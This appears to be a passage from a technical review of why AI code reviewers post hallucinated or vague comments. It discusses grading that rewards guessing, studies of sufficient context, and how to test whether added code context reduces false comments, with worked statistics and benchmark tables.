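Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training doesn't remove the guessing because many tests reward it. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer (the case *c* = 0 in the calculation above). They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code changes pass a project's tests.

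Their remedy is to state the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This is the same break-even rule as before, so a threshold of 0.3 gives a penalty of 3/7. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

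Asking a model not to guess may not be enough without such training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Telling a code reviewer to "comment only if you are certain" could fail in the same way.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly mathematical. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading rules, so they haven't shown how much of the guessing comes from grading. Their definition of an error also excludes cases that depend on context outside the prompt, as the `dial` case does. Code review differs from an exam because silence is often the correct response. A review test can reward silence on a sound change, but a test that measures only recall doesn't penalize unnecessary comments.

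Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. For example, the answer "sometime in autumn" is less likely to be wrong than "September 30", as is the review comment "this may affect connections" compared with a specific claim about certificates.

Human preferences can push a model the other way. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so an invented answer can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. A model reviewer could therefore learn to hedge or to guess, depending on whether its raters disliked hedges or mistakes more.

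### What models do when the context is insufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested whether models decline to answer when the material they receive isn't enough to answer a question. They call context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. Applying this definition requires only the question and the material, not the correct answer.

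The study used about 1,450 questions from three collections and gave each model up to 6,000 tokens of supporting text per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated whether the text was enough to answer the question, and its ratings were 93% accurate on 115 human-labelled examples. Another model-based check classified each answer as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

The models abstained less often once they had supporting text.

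| Model | Abstained without supporting text | Abstained with supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0% | 18.6% |

These figures don't prove that the models became overconfident, because some of the text contained the answer, which justified abstaining less. Separating the results by whether the text was sufficient gives better evidence. When the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, although Claude abstained more than the others. When the text was sufficient, they still made mistakes, and they usually hallucinated more often than they abstained.

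The leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or could combine what they had learned with part of the text. Other questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. Similarly, a model reviewing code may correctly answer a yes-or-no question such as "Does `false` turn off certificate checking?" without any evidence in the prompt.

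A reviewer that dropped every comment made with insufficient context would also lose the correct ones among them. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. They also trained models on examples with the answer "I don't know", but the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

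Those models are from 2024, but newer ones still guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It counts wrong answers against a model, while admitting ignorance costs nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

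The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their maximum effort settings. Google's models guessed much less at their high setting, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

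Which model looks better can depend on how heavily the scoring penalizes false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with no higher accuracy, so at most about 14% of its answers were wrong.

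| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Score if *c* = 0 | Score if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a correct one. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.54. A team that finds false alarms very disruptive might therefore prefer a model that gets fewer answers right but guesses less often.

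Models can also improve at declining to guess, with no loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Missing information can lead a model to guess, but how often it does so depends on the model.

These questions test what a model remembers, whereas a code reviewer has a diff to read and may be able to open files. A high score for factual knowledge also doesn't guarantee a lead in coding. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon first on AA-Omniscience but behind Claude Opus 5.5 on coding-agent tasks, with 59 points to 62. The rates show that current models often guess when they lack a fact, but they can't predict how many of a particular reviewer's comments will be wrong.

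### When the model had the fact

Missing information can't explain every bad comment. Qwen2.5 generated a comment requesting that `tlsClientConfig` be passed, even though the hunk shows that the call already passes it. Providing the definition of `dial` wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

Liu and colleagues examined this comment with feature attribution, a way to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to each word of the output. They used a method known as Input × Gradient:

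*A*ᵢ,ₜ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*y*ₜ / ∂*x*ᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the numerical form of an input token and *y*ₜ is the model's score for a token in the comment. The gradient, ∂*y*ₜ / ∂*x*ᵢ, measures how much that score would change if *x*ᵢ changed slightly. A higher *A* means the input token mattered more to that part of the comment.

Familiar names such as `tlsClientConfig` had the two highest attribution scores in the example, 0.137 and 0.118. The added `false` scored only 0.009, about a fifteenth of the highest. The names in the comment also had high logits, the raw scores a model gives possible tokens before converting them to probabilities. The logits were 14.1 for `tlsClientConfig` and about 13.6 for `dial`. So the wrong comment consisted largely of words that fitted the diff well.

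Liu and colleagues contrast this with the comment "Why is this needed?" on a change that added an import. The model drew mainly on the added line when it generated the word "this". They conclude that the balance between changed and unchanged code is an important cause of hallucination in code review.

The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it. Qwen2.5 wrote the comment, but the attribution scores came from Llama 3.1, so the scores don't directly show what happened inside Qwen2.5. Any comment that never mentions `false` is also likely to have a low score for it, whatever the reason for the omission. In the hunk as printed, `tlsClientConfig` appears only on the removed and added lines, which Liu and colleagues' formulas count as changed code. Qwen2.5 seems to have missed the difference between those two lines, which is a narrower problem than paying too much attention to unchanged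 code.

In another example from Liu and colleagues' study, a change added a constant, `ORDER_PATH`, with the value `"orderPath"`. The model CCT5 generated a comment suggesting that `orderPathKey` be replaced with `orderPath`, but `orderPathKey` didn't appear anywhere in the change. They suggest that diffs may increase the risk of hallucination because they are fragmentary, but they did not vary the context to test this.

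Kalai and colleagues give a simpler case. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The word was already in the prompt, so searching for more documents wouldn't have helped. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counted letters reliably by working through them. A reviewer that misreads a diff may likewise need to compare the old and new lines more carefully rather than read extra files.

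### Instructions that demand findings

A prompt can also cause bad comments by not letting the reviewer stay silent. Suppose the instruction is "List five problems with this change", and the reviewer has five possible findings, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 of being correct. If a correct finding gains 1 point and a false alarm loses 1 point, only the first two are worth posting, but the instruction requires all five.

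| Instruction | Comments posted | Expected precision | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only what is worth posting | 2 | 75% | 1.0 |
| Post exactly five findings | 5 | 39% | −1.1 |

The reviewer could avoid some of the false alarms by making its last three comments generic. Either way, the instruction has made the review worse. Full access to the repository wouldn't solve this, because if the change has only one defect, a reviewer that knows everything about the code must still write four more comments.

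Liu and colleagues' models had a less obvious quota. They had to write one comment per change, and their training data contained no examples where the right response was no comment. This may have contributed to the empty summaries and justifications, though the study had no comparison with models trained to leave some changes without a comment.

### Telling missing information from unused information

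A tester can separate these causes by taking one claim at a time that the full repository shows to be false and changing one part of the prompt. For example, the reviewer might have commented, "Passing `false` turns off certificate checking," when `false` actually turns off retries.

1. Write down the fact that would settle the claim. Here it is the part of `dial` that uses the new argument.
2. Check whether the original prompt contained this fact. For an agent, check the log of files that it opened. As in Joren and colleagues' test, the person checking needs only the question and the material, and shouldn't see the reviewer's answer.
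3. If the fact was missing, run the review many times with the original prompt, many times with the fact added, and many times with an irrelevant function of similar length added instead. The last version shows whether the extra length alone changes the comments.
4. If the fact was already there, ask the model about it directly. For the `tlsClientConfig` comment, the question would be "Which arguments does the new call pass?" Then remove `, false` from the added line and run the review again to see whether the comment depends on the change at all.
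5. In a separate set of runs, remove any quota and state that no comments is an acceptable answer.

Suppose the certificate claim appears in 12 of 20 reviews with the original prompt, 11 of 20 with the irrelevant function, and 1 of 20 with the relevant part of `dial`. Then the missing definition was a cause of the claim. If the claim instead appeared in 11 of 20 reviews with the definition, the model would be failing to use it.

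| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The claim becomes rarer with the missing fact but not with irrelevant code. | The model lacked the fact and guessed. |
| The claim becomes equally rare with either addition. | The longer prompt changed the comments, whatever it contained. |
| The claim stays common after the fact is in the prompt. | The model does not use the fact. |
| The model answers a direct question correctly but keeps making the claim. | The model can read the code but does not check its comment against it. |
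| The claim becomes rarer when silence is acceptable. | The instructions put pressure on the model to comment. |

The same claim can have more than one explanation. A model that lacks the definition could have asked about `false` or said nothing, so a wrong assertion reflects both the missing fact and the model's willingness to guess. The tester could fix it by supplying the definition or by making the model more cautious, but only the definition would also help the model find real defects in `dial`.

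Vague comments need a slightly different test because they often contain no false claim to track. For "Please make sure this is tested", the tester can give the reviewer the definition of `dial` and count how often it then makes a specific comment, or none, instead. If the remark stays just as common, the tester should next check the instructions and whether the grading rewards such remarks.

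## Testing whether added context helps

In a context comparison, the same model reviews the same code changes with different context in the prompt. If hallucinated comments become rarer when the prompt includes more of the code and nothing else differs, the added code is the likely reason. However, most published comparisons also varied something else or measured overall accuracy instead of hallucination. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may differ for current models.

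### Setting up the comparison

A tester can start with the bare diff and add one kind of context at a time. For the `d.dial` change, one version of the prompt might add the pull request description and another the definition of `dial`. The model, its settings, the instructions and the output limit should be the same in every version. If the fuller prompt also includes the instruction "check the definitions below", the tester can't tell whether the definitions or the extra instruction caused any change in the comments.

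As in the test of a single claim, one version should add irrelevant text of the same length. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used random blocks of code from other files in the same commit. These blocks may occasionally be relevant, so this control could slightly understate the benefit of well-chosen code.

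Each version also needs several runs because the same prompt can produce different reviews. Yu and colleagues ran every prompt three times and used entropy to measure how much the ratings of the answers varied. Entropy is 0 when all three ratings match and about 0.92 when only two do. For GPT-4 given a list of weakness types, the average on Python files was 0.94. A typical file therefore varied about as much as a two-to-one split, so a single run could easily have made one prompt look better by luck.

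The graders shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced a comment, and they should grade the comments from all versions in one shuffled batch in case their standards drift. A comment that names a file outside the diff may still reveal its version. The tester can check how often this happened by asking the graders afterwards to guess which version produced each comment.

The graders must also judge every version against the same evidence. Suppose both prompts produce the comment "Passing `false` turns off retries", and the definition of `dial`, which only the fuller prompt includes, shows that this is true. If graders check each comment against the prompt that produced it, they will count this one as hallucinated with the bare diff and grounded with the fuller prompt. The hallucination rate would then fall even if the model wrote the same comments. Using the whole repository as evidence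 for both versions avoids this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the reviewer on 100 pull requests twice, once with only the diff and once with a prompt that includes more context. Graders record whether each review contains at least one hallucinated comment.

| | Fuller prompt: hallucinated comment | Fuller prompt: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare diff: hallucinated comment** | 20 | 25 |
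| **Bare diff: none** | 9 | 46 |

The bare diff led to hallucinated comments on 45 pull requests and the fuller prompt on 29. On 66 pull requests the result was the same both times, so these don't favour either prompt. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 34. If the prompts were equally good, about 17 of these would go each way. The statistic is

(25 − 9)² / (25 + 9) = 7.53.

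If the prompts were equally good, a value this high would occur about 0.6% of the time. An exact version of the test, which treats the 34 results as coin tosses, gives 0.9%. Both are below the usual 5% threshold, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hallucination rate fell by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 27 points, so the true benefit could still be small.

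The tester can conclude that, with this model and these instructions, the fuller prompt makes hallucinated comments less likely on similar pull requests. The improvement might come from the prompt's extra length rather than the added facts. To check, the tester should compare the fuller prompt with the irrelevant-text version in the same way.

The result also doesn't show that the comments improved. Suppose the reviewer posted 300 comments when given only the diff, 60 of them hallucinated, and 150 when given the fuller prompt, 36 of them hallucinated. The share of hallucinated comments would have risen from 20% to 24%, and fewer pull requests would have had a hallucinated comment only because the reviewer posted fewer comments. The tester should therefore also report the number of comments, the share that were vague and the number of known problems found.

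Runs on the same pull request tend to give similar results, so three runs of 100 pull requests should not be treated as 300 independent results. One solution is to count each pull request once, using the result that occurred in most of its runs. The threshold should also be stricter if the tester tries several kinds of context. With five comparisons, a simple correction lowers it from 5% to 1%, which the example only just meets.

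### Descriptions of intent

A description can tell the reviewer what the code is supposed to do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, using 492 short Python programs that AI tools had written for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Of these, 234 passed all their tests and 258 failed at least one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each program was correct and rewrote it if necessary, with or without the exercise description. The results are averages over three runs.

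With the description, GPT-4o accurately judged whether a program was correct 68.50% of the time, and Gemini 63.89%. Both did worse without it. Gemini's accuracy fell to 55.56%, barely better than the 52.4% it would have scored by calling every program incorrect. The description also reduced the share of correct programs that Gemini's rewrites broke, from 23.79% to 13.53%.

The models still raised false alarms when they had descriptions. Cihan and colleagues also tested them on HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which are all correct. With the description, GPT-4o accepted only 42.07% of them and Gemini 66.67%.

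This comparison probably exaggerates how much a pull request description would help. A HumanEval description specifies what the program must do, and without it the model has to guess what counts as correct. A pull request titled "Add flag to dial" gives much less detail. The study measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and rewrites, so it doesn't show whether the models' written feedback became less vague or contained fewer false claims.

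In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real changes. Their collection, ContextCRBench, links hunks from 90 GitHub projects to the pull request description, the issue (the bug report or request behind the change) and the enclosing function or class before and after the change. They tested four commercial and four open-weight models on a sample of 1,080 hunks. The models had to decide whether a change should be merged, find the line a human had commented on, and write a comment.

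| Added to the diff | Merge decision right: commercial | Merge decision right: open | Line right on first guess: commercial | Line right on first guess: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.22% | 43.23% | 16.41% | 20.05% |
| Issue | 45.28% | 45.54% | 18.87% | 19.84% |
| Pull request description | 49.69% | 50.81% | 16.62% | 19.75% |
| Issue and description | 50.46% | 50.06% | 18.54% | 19.61% |
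| Enclosing code, before and after | 42.23% | 45.62% | 15.97% | 18.68% |
| All of these | 50.14% | 49.66% | 17.36% | 18.45% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text about the change helps most, especially with merge decisions. The commercial models' accuracy on that task rose from 28% to 50%, but half of the changes in the sample had been merged, so random guessing would also score 50%. A lack of information can't explain the initial 28%, which is so far below chance that reversing every answer would have scored about 72%. The models may have had a systematic bias, or the labels may not have matched the question.

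Hu and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The commercial models' average rose from 36.08 to 64.74 with all the context, but a model that always gave the positive answer on a balanced sample would score 66.7. The averages for precision and F1 imply that, with all the context, the commercial models gave the positive answer about nine times out of ten. The added context shifted these models toward the positive answer, but there is little sign that it helped them tell good changes from bad ones.

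The other two tasks, finding the line and writing the comment, are more informative. Adding the issue raised the commercial models' success at finding the line by about 2.5 points but did not help the open models. Adding the enclosing code slightly lowered the average for both groups. Hu and colleagues scored the written comments with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a comment shares with the human one. Adding the issue raised this score from 17.72 to 18.77 for the commercial models and from 14.70 to 15.95 for the open ones.

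Word overlap can't detect a hallucination. If a human correctly wrote "Passing `false` turns off retries", a model's comment that "Passing `false` turns off logging" would share almost every word with it and still be wrong. ContextCRBench therefore doesn't show whether any kind of context made false or vague comments rarer.

One of its examples does show how explaining a change's purpose can prevent an unfounded warning. A change to the search engine Elasticsearch deleted a comparison of `shardIndex` from a method that checks whether two results are equal. Given only the diff, Claude 3.5 Sonnet advised against merging because the deletion "could potentially lead to incorrect equality checks". Given the issue and description as well, it identified the deletion as part of the fix and approved the change. However, a model might also approve a faulty change because the description sounds convincing,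 so a test should include faulty changes with reasonable descriptions.

### Checklists and project facts

A prompt can also name the project or list what to look for. Yu and colleagues tried both in their study of security defects. They put each answer in one of four categories:

- **Instrumental:** it names the same type of defect as the human reviewer, in the right lines, and describes it usefully.
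- **Helpful:** it points towards the defect, but the type or location is somewhat off, or the description is too broad or partly wrong.
- **Uncertain:** it reports only other defects, which the raters could not confirm.
- **Misleading:** it gives no useful information, for example because it reports no defects.

The I-score is the share of instrumental answers, and the looser IH-score adds the helpful ones. The M-score is the share of misleading answers. It includes missed defects as well as other failures, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The table shows averages over three runs, with 421 or 422 files for GPT-4 and 503 for DeepSeek-R1.

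| Prompt | GPT-4: I | GPT-4: IH | GPT-4: M | DeepSeek-R1: I | DeepSeek-R1: IH | DeepSeek-R1: M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.58% | 8.53% | 57.89% | 9.28% | 11.93% | 32.80% |
| Project name | 3.71% | 8.63% | 62.88% | 7.43% | 9.08% | 26.11% |
| Mention of a weakness catalogue | 3.63% | 8.92% | 45.33% | 7.49% | 8.88% | 25.38% |
| List of ten weakness types | 5.30% | 12.91% | 41.09% | 9.05% | 10.87% | 26.64% |
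| Commit message and invented files | 4.35% | 10.29% | 51.07% | 7.36% | 9.74% | 40.16% |
| Commit message, step-by-step reasoning | – | – | – | 9.61% | 12.33% | 31.25% |

The list raised GPT-4's IH-score by 4.4 points but its I-score by only 0.7, so most of the gain was in answers that were only helpful. Since the helpful category accepts descriptions that are too broad, some of the gain may come from vague answers. GPT-4 also reported more defects that nobody could confirm. These uncertain answers, the remainder after the IH- and M-scores, rose from about 34% to 46% of the total. Merely mentioning the catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, increased uncertain answers by almost as much but did not produce the list's gain in the IH-score.

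For DeepSeek-R1, the list lowered the IH-score by about one percentage point overall. It raised the score on Python files from 7.83% to 9.26% and lowered it on C and C++ files from 15.49% to 12.27%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the list suited the Python files because most of their defects were race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of parallel operations. They think its broad categories poorly matched several common C and C++ defects, such as integer overflow.

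Adding the project name to the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4's IH-score, but DeepSeek-R1's fell by almost three points, or about 14 files. The prompt also told the model to act as a code reviewer for that project, and this instruction could have caused the drop.

Invented context can make a review worse. Yu and colleagues asked the models to write supplementary code based on the commit message and then review the original file alongside that code. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with this prompt than with the basic one, and in some cases the invented code made the real defect look harmless. When the prompt instead included the commit message and an instruction to reason step by step, with no invented files, its IH-score was slightly higher than with the basic prompt. That gain could have come from the instruction rather than the commit message.

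Yu and colleagues counted vague statements and hallucinations for only one prompt per model, so their study can't show whether a list or a project name changed the rate of either.

### Nearby and similar code

Sun and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons, on 1,438 hunks from 54 Go projects. They used DeepSeek-V3 and averaged three runs. They scored each comment by passing it to CodeReviewer, a model that revises code in response to a comment and shares its name with the dataset. A review succeeded if at least one comment led to exactly the revision the developers made. Comments by human reviewers succeeded only 36.09% of the time, so the measure misses many good comments.

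The main experiment asked the model to list every issue it could find.

| Code added to the hunk | Average lines added | Comments per hunk | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.83% |
| Random blocks from other files in the commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.04% |
| Enclosing function | 67 | 3.7 | 23.62% |
| Definitions and uses of names on the changed lines | 81 | 3.7 | 23.71% |
| Similar code from other files in the commit | 83 | 3.9 | 23.99% |
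| Enclosing function and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.59% |
| Function, definitions and uses, and similar code | 216 | 4.3 | 24.87% |

Adding the enclosing function and similar code together raised the success rate by 3.76 points, a statistically significant gain by McNemar's test. Based on the reported effect size, roughly 90 hunks changed from failure to success and 35 from success to failure. Adding random code of the same length raised the rate by 1.21 points, about a third as much. The choice of code therefore seems to matter, but without the random code for comparison, the whole gain would have appeared to come from that choice.

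Part of the gain may also come from the number of comments. A hunk counts as a success if any one of its comments succeeds, and the model wrote 4.1 comments per hunk with the added code, compared with 3.1 without it. When the instructions allowed only one comment, the same added code raised the success rate by just 1.16 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to how the model prioritizes issues, since it may detect the issue the human raised but report a different one. Either way, a tool that posts one comment per hunk would probably see the smaller gain.

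In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single run without extra code succeeded on 314 hunks. Combining the comments from two such runs, after dropping duplicates and comments that led to no revision, gave 353 successes, even though the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) was set to 0. Replacing one of the two runs with a run that had the enclosing function and similar code gave about 403. This gain of about 50 is better evidence for context than the original comparison, because both totals come from two runs.

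In one example, adding similar code turned a generic remark into a useful comment. A change introduced a function, `DeleteBuildOrFail`, that called an old version of an API, and the human reviewer asked, "Shouldn't this be V1beta1?" When DeepSeek-V3 saw only the hunk and could raise one issue, it suggested checking that the build existed before deleting it, which would fit many deletion functions. When it also saw similar code that used the newer version and could list several issues, it recommended that version in its second comment.

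More code sometimes made the comments worse. On a change to the database Dolt, the human reviewer wanted a test to keep checking for an error. DeepSeek-V3 raised this in its first comment when it had only the diff hunk. When it also had the enclosing function and similar code, it wrote four comments that only justified the change. On another change, its suggestion was less specific when it had similar code in addition to the function, definitions and uses.

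Adding definitions and uses to the best combination also lowered the success rate, from 25.59% to 24.87%, although they had helped on their own. The model may have used the longer prompt poorly, since accurate extra material would not make an ideal reasoner worse on average. But the difference is only about ten hunks and could be chance. Even so, it is a reason to test combinations as well as single additions.

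The effect of added context also depended on the reviewer's instructions. When Sun and colleagues removed the list of defect types and the review guidelines, the enclosing function still added 1.48 points. Similar code no longer helped on its own (−0.27 points), and neither did definitions and uses (−0.07 points). A tester who rewrites a reviewer's instructions should therefore repeat the context comparison.

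The success rate doesn't measure hallucination. A review with one successful comment and three false ones scores as well as a review with only the successful comment. The success rate reflects vagueness only indirectly, since a comment too vague to produce a revision can't succeed.

The best amount of code to provide may differ between models. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a set of review tasks from Python projects, compares models' scores when they are given one, three or five files retrieved by keyword search. With one file, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to its score with the benchmark's reference context, while the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o varied more with the number of files. These scores measure overall quality and don't separate false comments from vague ones.

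### Retrieved examples

The system in *LAURA* combines retrieved examples of past reviews with the change's description, surrounding code and detailed review guidance. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed the parts one at a time and had people rate the comments on 384 changes. The IH-score here is the share of comments that fully or partly matched the human reviewer's.

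| Version | GPT-4o: IH-score | DeepSeek-V3: IH-score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| Full system | 42.2% | 40.4% |
| Without description and surrounding code | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| Without retrieved examples | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Without guidance | 37.2% | 35.4% |

Removing the examples lowered GPT-4o's result by 4.4 points, or about 17 changes. *LAURA* gives only the totals, not how many individual changes got better or worse. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 17 would be significant at the 5% level only if at most 75 changes had switched, counting both directions together. The drop is similar for both models, which makes a real benefit from the examples more likely, but the evidence is weaker than in the Go study.

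The grading was also less rigorous than in the main comparison with the plain prompt. In that comparison, the raters did not know which system had written each comment, and they agreed well on a shared batch. For the reduced versions, they divided the changes among themselves, so only one person rated each comment. The full system has identical scores in both sets of results, which suggests that they rated it before the reduced versions. A small shift in their standards could have affected the differences between the full system and the reduced versions.

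Unlike the other comparisons, this one has a score that covers factual errors, the M-score. It also covers incorrect suggestions and comments that raters marked as misleading because they contradicted the human comment, were irrelevant or incomprehensible, or offered nothing meaningful. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.8% both with and without the examples, or about three comments each time. With so few cases, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

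The true rate of false comments could be much higher. The raters classed 57% of the full GPT-4o system's comments as uncertain, meaning that they did not overlap with the human comment and contained no evident error. The changes came from a pool of 1,807 projects, which the raters could not know in detail, so they could have classed a false claim about code outside the prompt as uncertain. The same could have happened with Liu and colleagues' "unsure" class.

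Retrieved examples can also cause a kind of hallucination that can't occur with a bare diff. When the researchers removed the guidance but kept the examples, the models occasionally commented on an example instead of the change under review. Testers should count these comments separately, because clearer labels in the prompt may be enough to prevent them.

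## When longer prompts do not help

Sun and colleagues found that well-chosen extra code improved reviews a little. Two benchmarks from early 2026 offer only weak evidence that extra code can make reviews worse. On Kumar's SWE-PRBench, all eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the leanest, but the extra context is only one of several possible causes. *AACR-Bench* reports that adding code found by text matching cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 31%, though this drop almost certainly comes from mislabelled rows in a table.

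### Three prompts and eight models

Kumar tested the models on 100 of the benchmark's 350 pull requests. Human reviewers had left at least two substantive comments on each one, and these comments served as the list of known issues. The evidence for the issues was on the changed lines in 40 of the pull requests, elsewhere in the same file in another 40, and in other files in the remaining 20.

Each model reviewed every pull request with three prompts:

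| Prompt | Contents | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Leanest ("diff only") | Task instructions, title, shortened description, a summary of the change written by a language model, and the diff | 2,000 tokens |
| Middle | The same, plus code from the changed files and, for some changes, material on related code | 2,200 tokens |
| Fullest | The same, plus the names and assertions of tests | 2,500 tokens |

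The instructions called for four to six issues per pull request, each traceable to a specific line. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, then gave every comment one of three labels. The examples below are invented and assume a human reviewer of the `d.dial` change asked for a named constant instead of `false`.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The comment raises the same issue as a human comment, in the same area, and would lead to the same kind of change. | "Please replace the bare `false` with a named constant." |
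| Plausible | The comment makes a correct and reasonable point about the code in the prompt, but no human reviewer raised it. | "This line returns the result of `dial` without logging which host it tried." |
| Fabricated | The comment refers to code that is not in the prompt, makes a false claim or describes a bug that does not exist. | "The new call no longer passes `hostName`." |

There is no label for vague comments. "Please make sure this is tested" would probably count as plausible, which costs a reviewer little.

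The score for one pull request is

*s* = 0.40*r* + 0.25*p* + 0.15*a* + 0.10*q* + 0.05*e* − 0.25*h* − 0.15*ρ* − 0.10*φ*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *r* is recall, *p* is precision, *a* measures how closely the matched comments resemble the human ones, *q* is how actionable the comments are, and *e* is the share of comments that the judge confirmed. The penalties are for the share of fabricated comments (*h*), for repetition (*ρ*) and for reviews in which more than 70% of the comments are merely plausible (*φ*). Even a perfect review scores only 0.95, because the positive weights don't add up to 1.

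Suppose a pull request has five known issues and the model posts five comments. Each known issue it finds raises the score by 0.08 through recall alone, while each fabricated comment lowers it by 0.05. A model that finds more issues can therefore score higher even if it also makes some false claims.

| Model | Leanest | Middle | Fullest | Known issues found, leanest prompt | Fabricated comments, average of all prompts |
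|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 30.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
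| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 22.3% | 41.7% |

The average score fell from 0.147 with the leanest prompt to 0.110 with the middle one and 0.105 with the fullest. Nearly all of the drop came with the first addition to the prompt. Kumar describes the decline as monotonic (falling at each step), but both Mistral models scored higher with the fullest prompt than with the middle one.

The ranking of the three prompts doesn't seem to depend on which model is the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded 127 of GPT-4o-mini's comments, its grades matched GPT-5.2's on 79% of them and put the prompts in the same order. But the eight models are not independent tests, because they all reviewed the same pull requests with the same prompts, and a flaw in how the prompts were built would affect every model.

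### What else changed between the prompts

Kumar concludes that the models fail to attend to the changed lines when the prompt includes surrounding code, and recommends using only the diff. The study doesn't test this explanation, because it includes no prompt with irrelevant text of the same length and no prompt that marks the changed lines more clearly. Kumar leaves clearer marking for future work.

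The recommendation also goes too far because the "diff only" prompt contained more than a diff. It included the author's description and the summary of the change, and Kumar reports that adding the summary measurably reduced hallucinations. This prompt, the best of the three, therefore already had useful context, and the study never compared it with a bare diff.

The added code may also have pushed out part of the diff. The middle prompt was only 200 tokens longer than the leanest, but the paper's appendix lists a budget of 400 to 800 tokens for code from the changed files alone. If that code took up even 400 tokens, another part of the prompt must have shrunk. For prompts with tests, Kumar aimed to make the diff about 40% of the total, or 1,000 tokens in the fullest prompt. The leanest prompt had about 1,600 tokens left for the diff and the task instructions after the summary and the pull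 request's details.

The appendix gives ranges, not the length of the diff in each prompt, so it isn't enough to answer the question. The program that built the prompts left out any file that didn't fit in full, so going slightly over the limit could have removed every changed line in a file. Kumar published the prompts, so a tester could measure the diffs directly.

Even the shortest prompt often had an incomplete diff, because it included at most four files and the median pull request in the benchmark changed six. A model could find an issue in a changed file it never received only by luck, so the recall of 21% to 31% understates what the models could do with the full diff.

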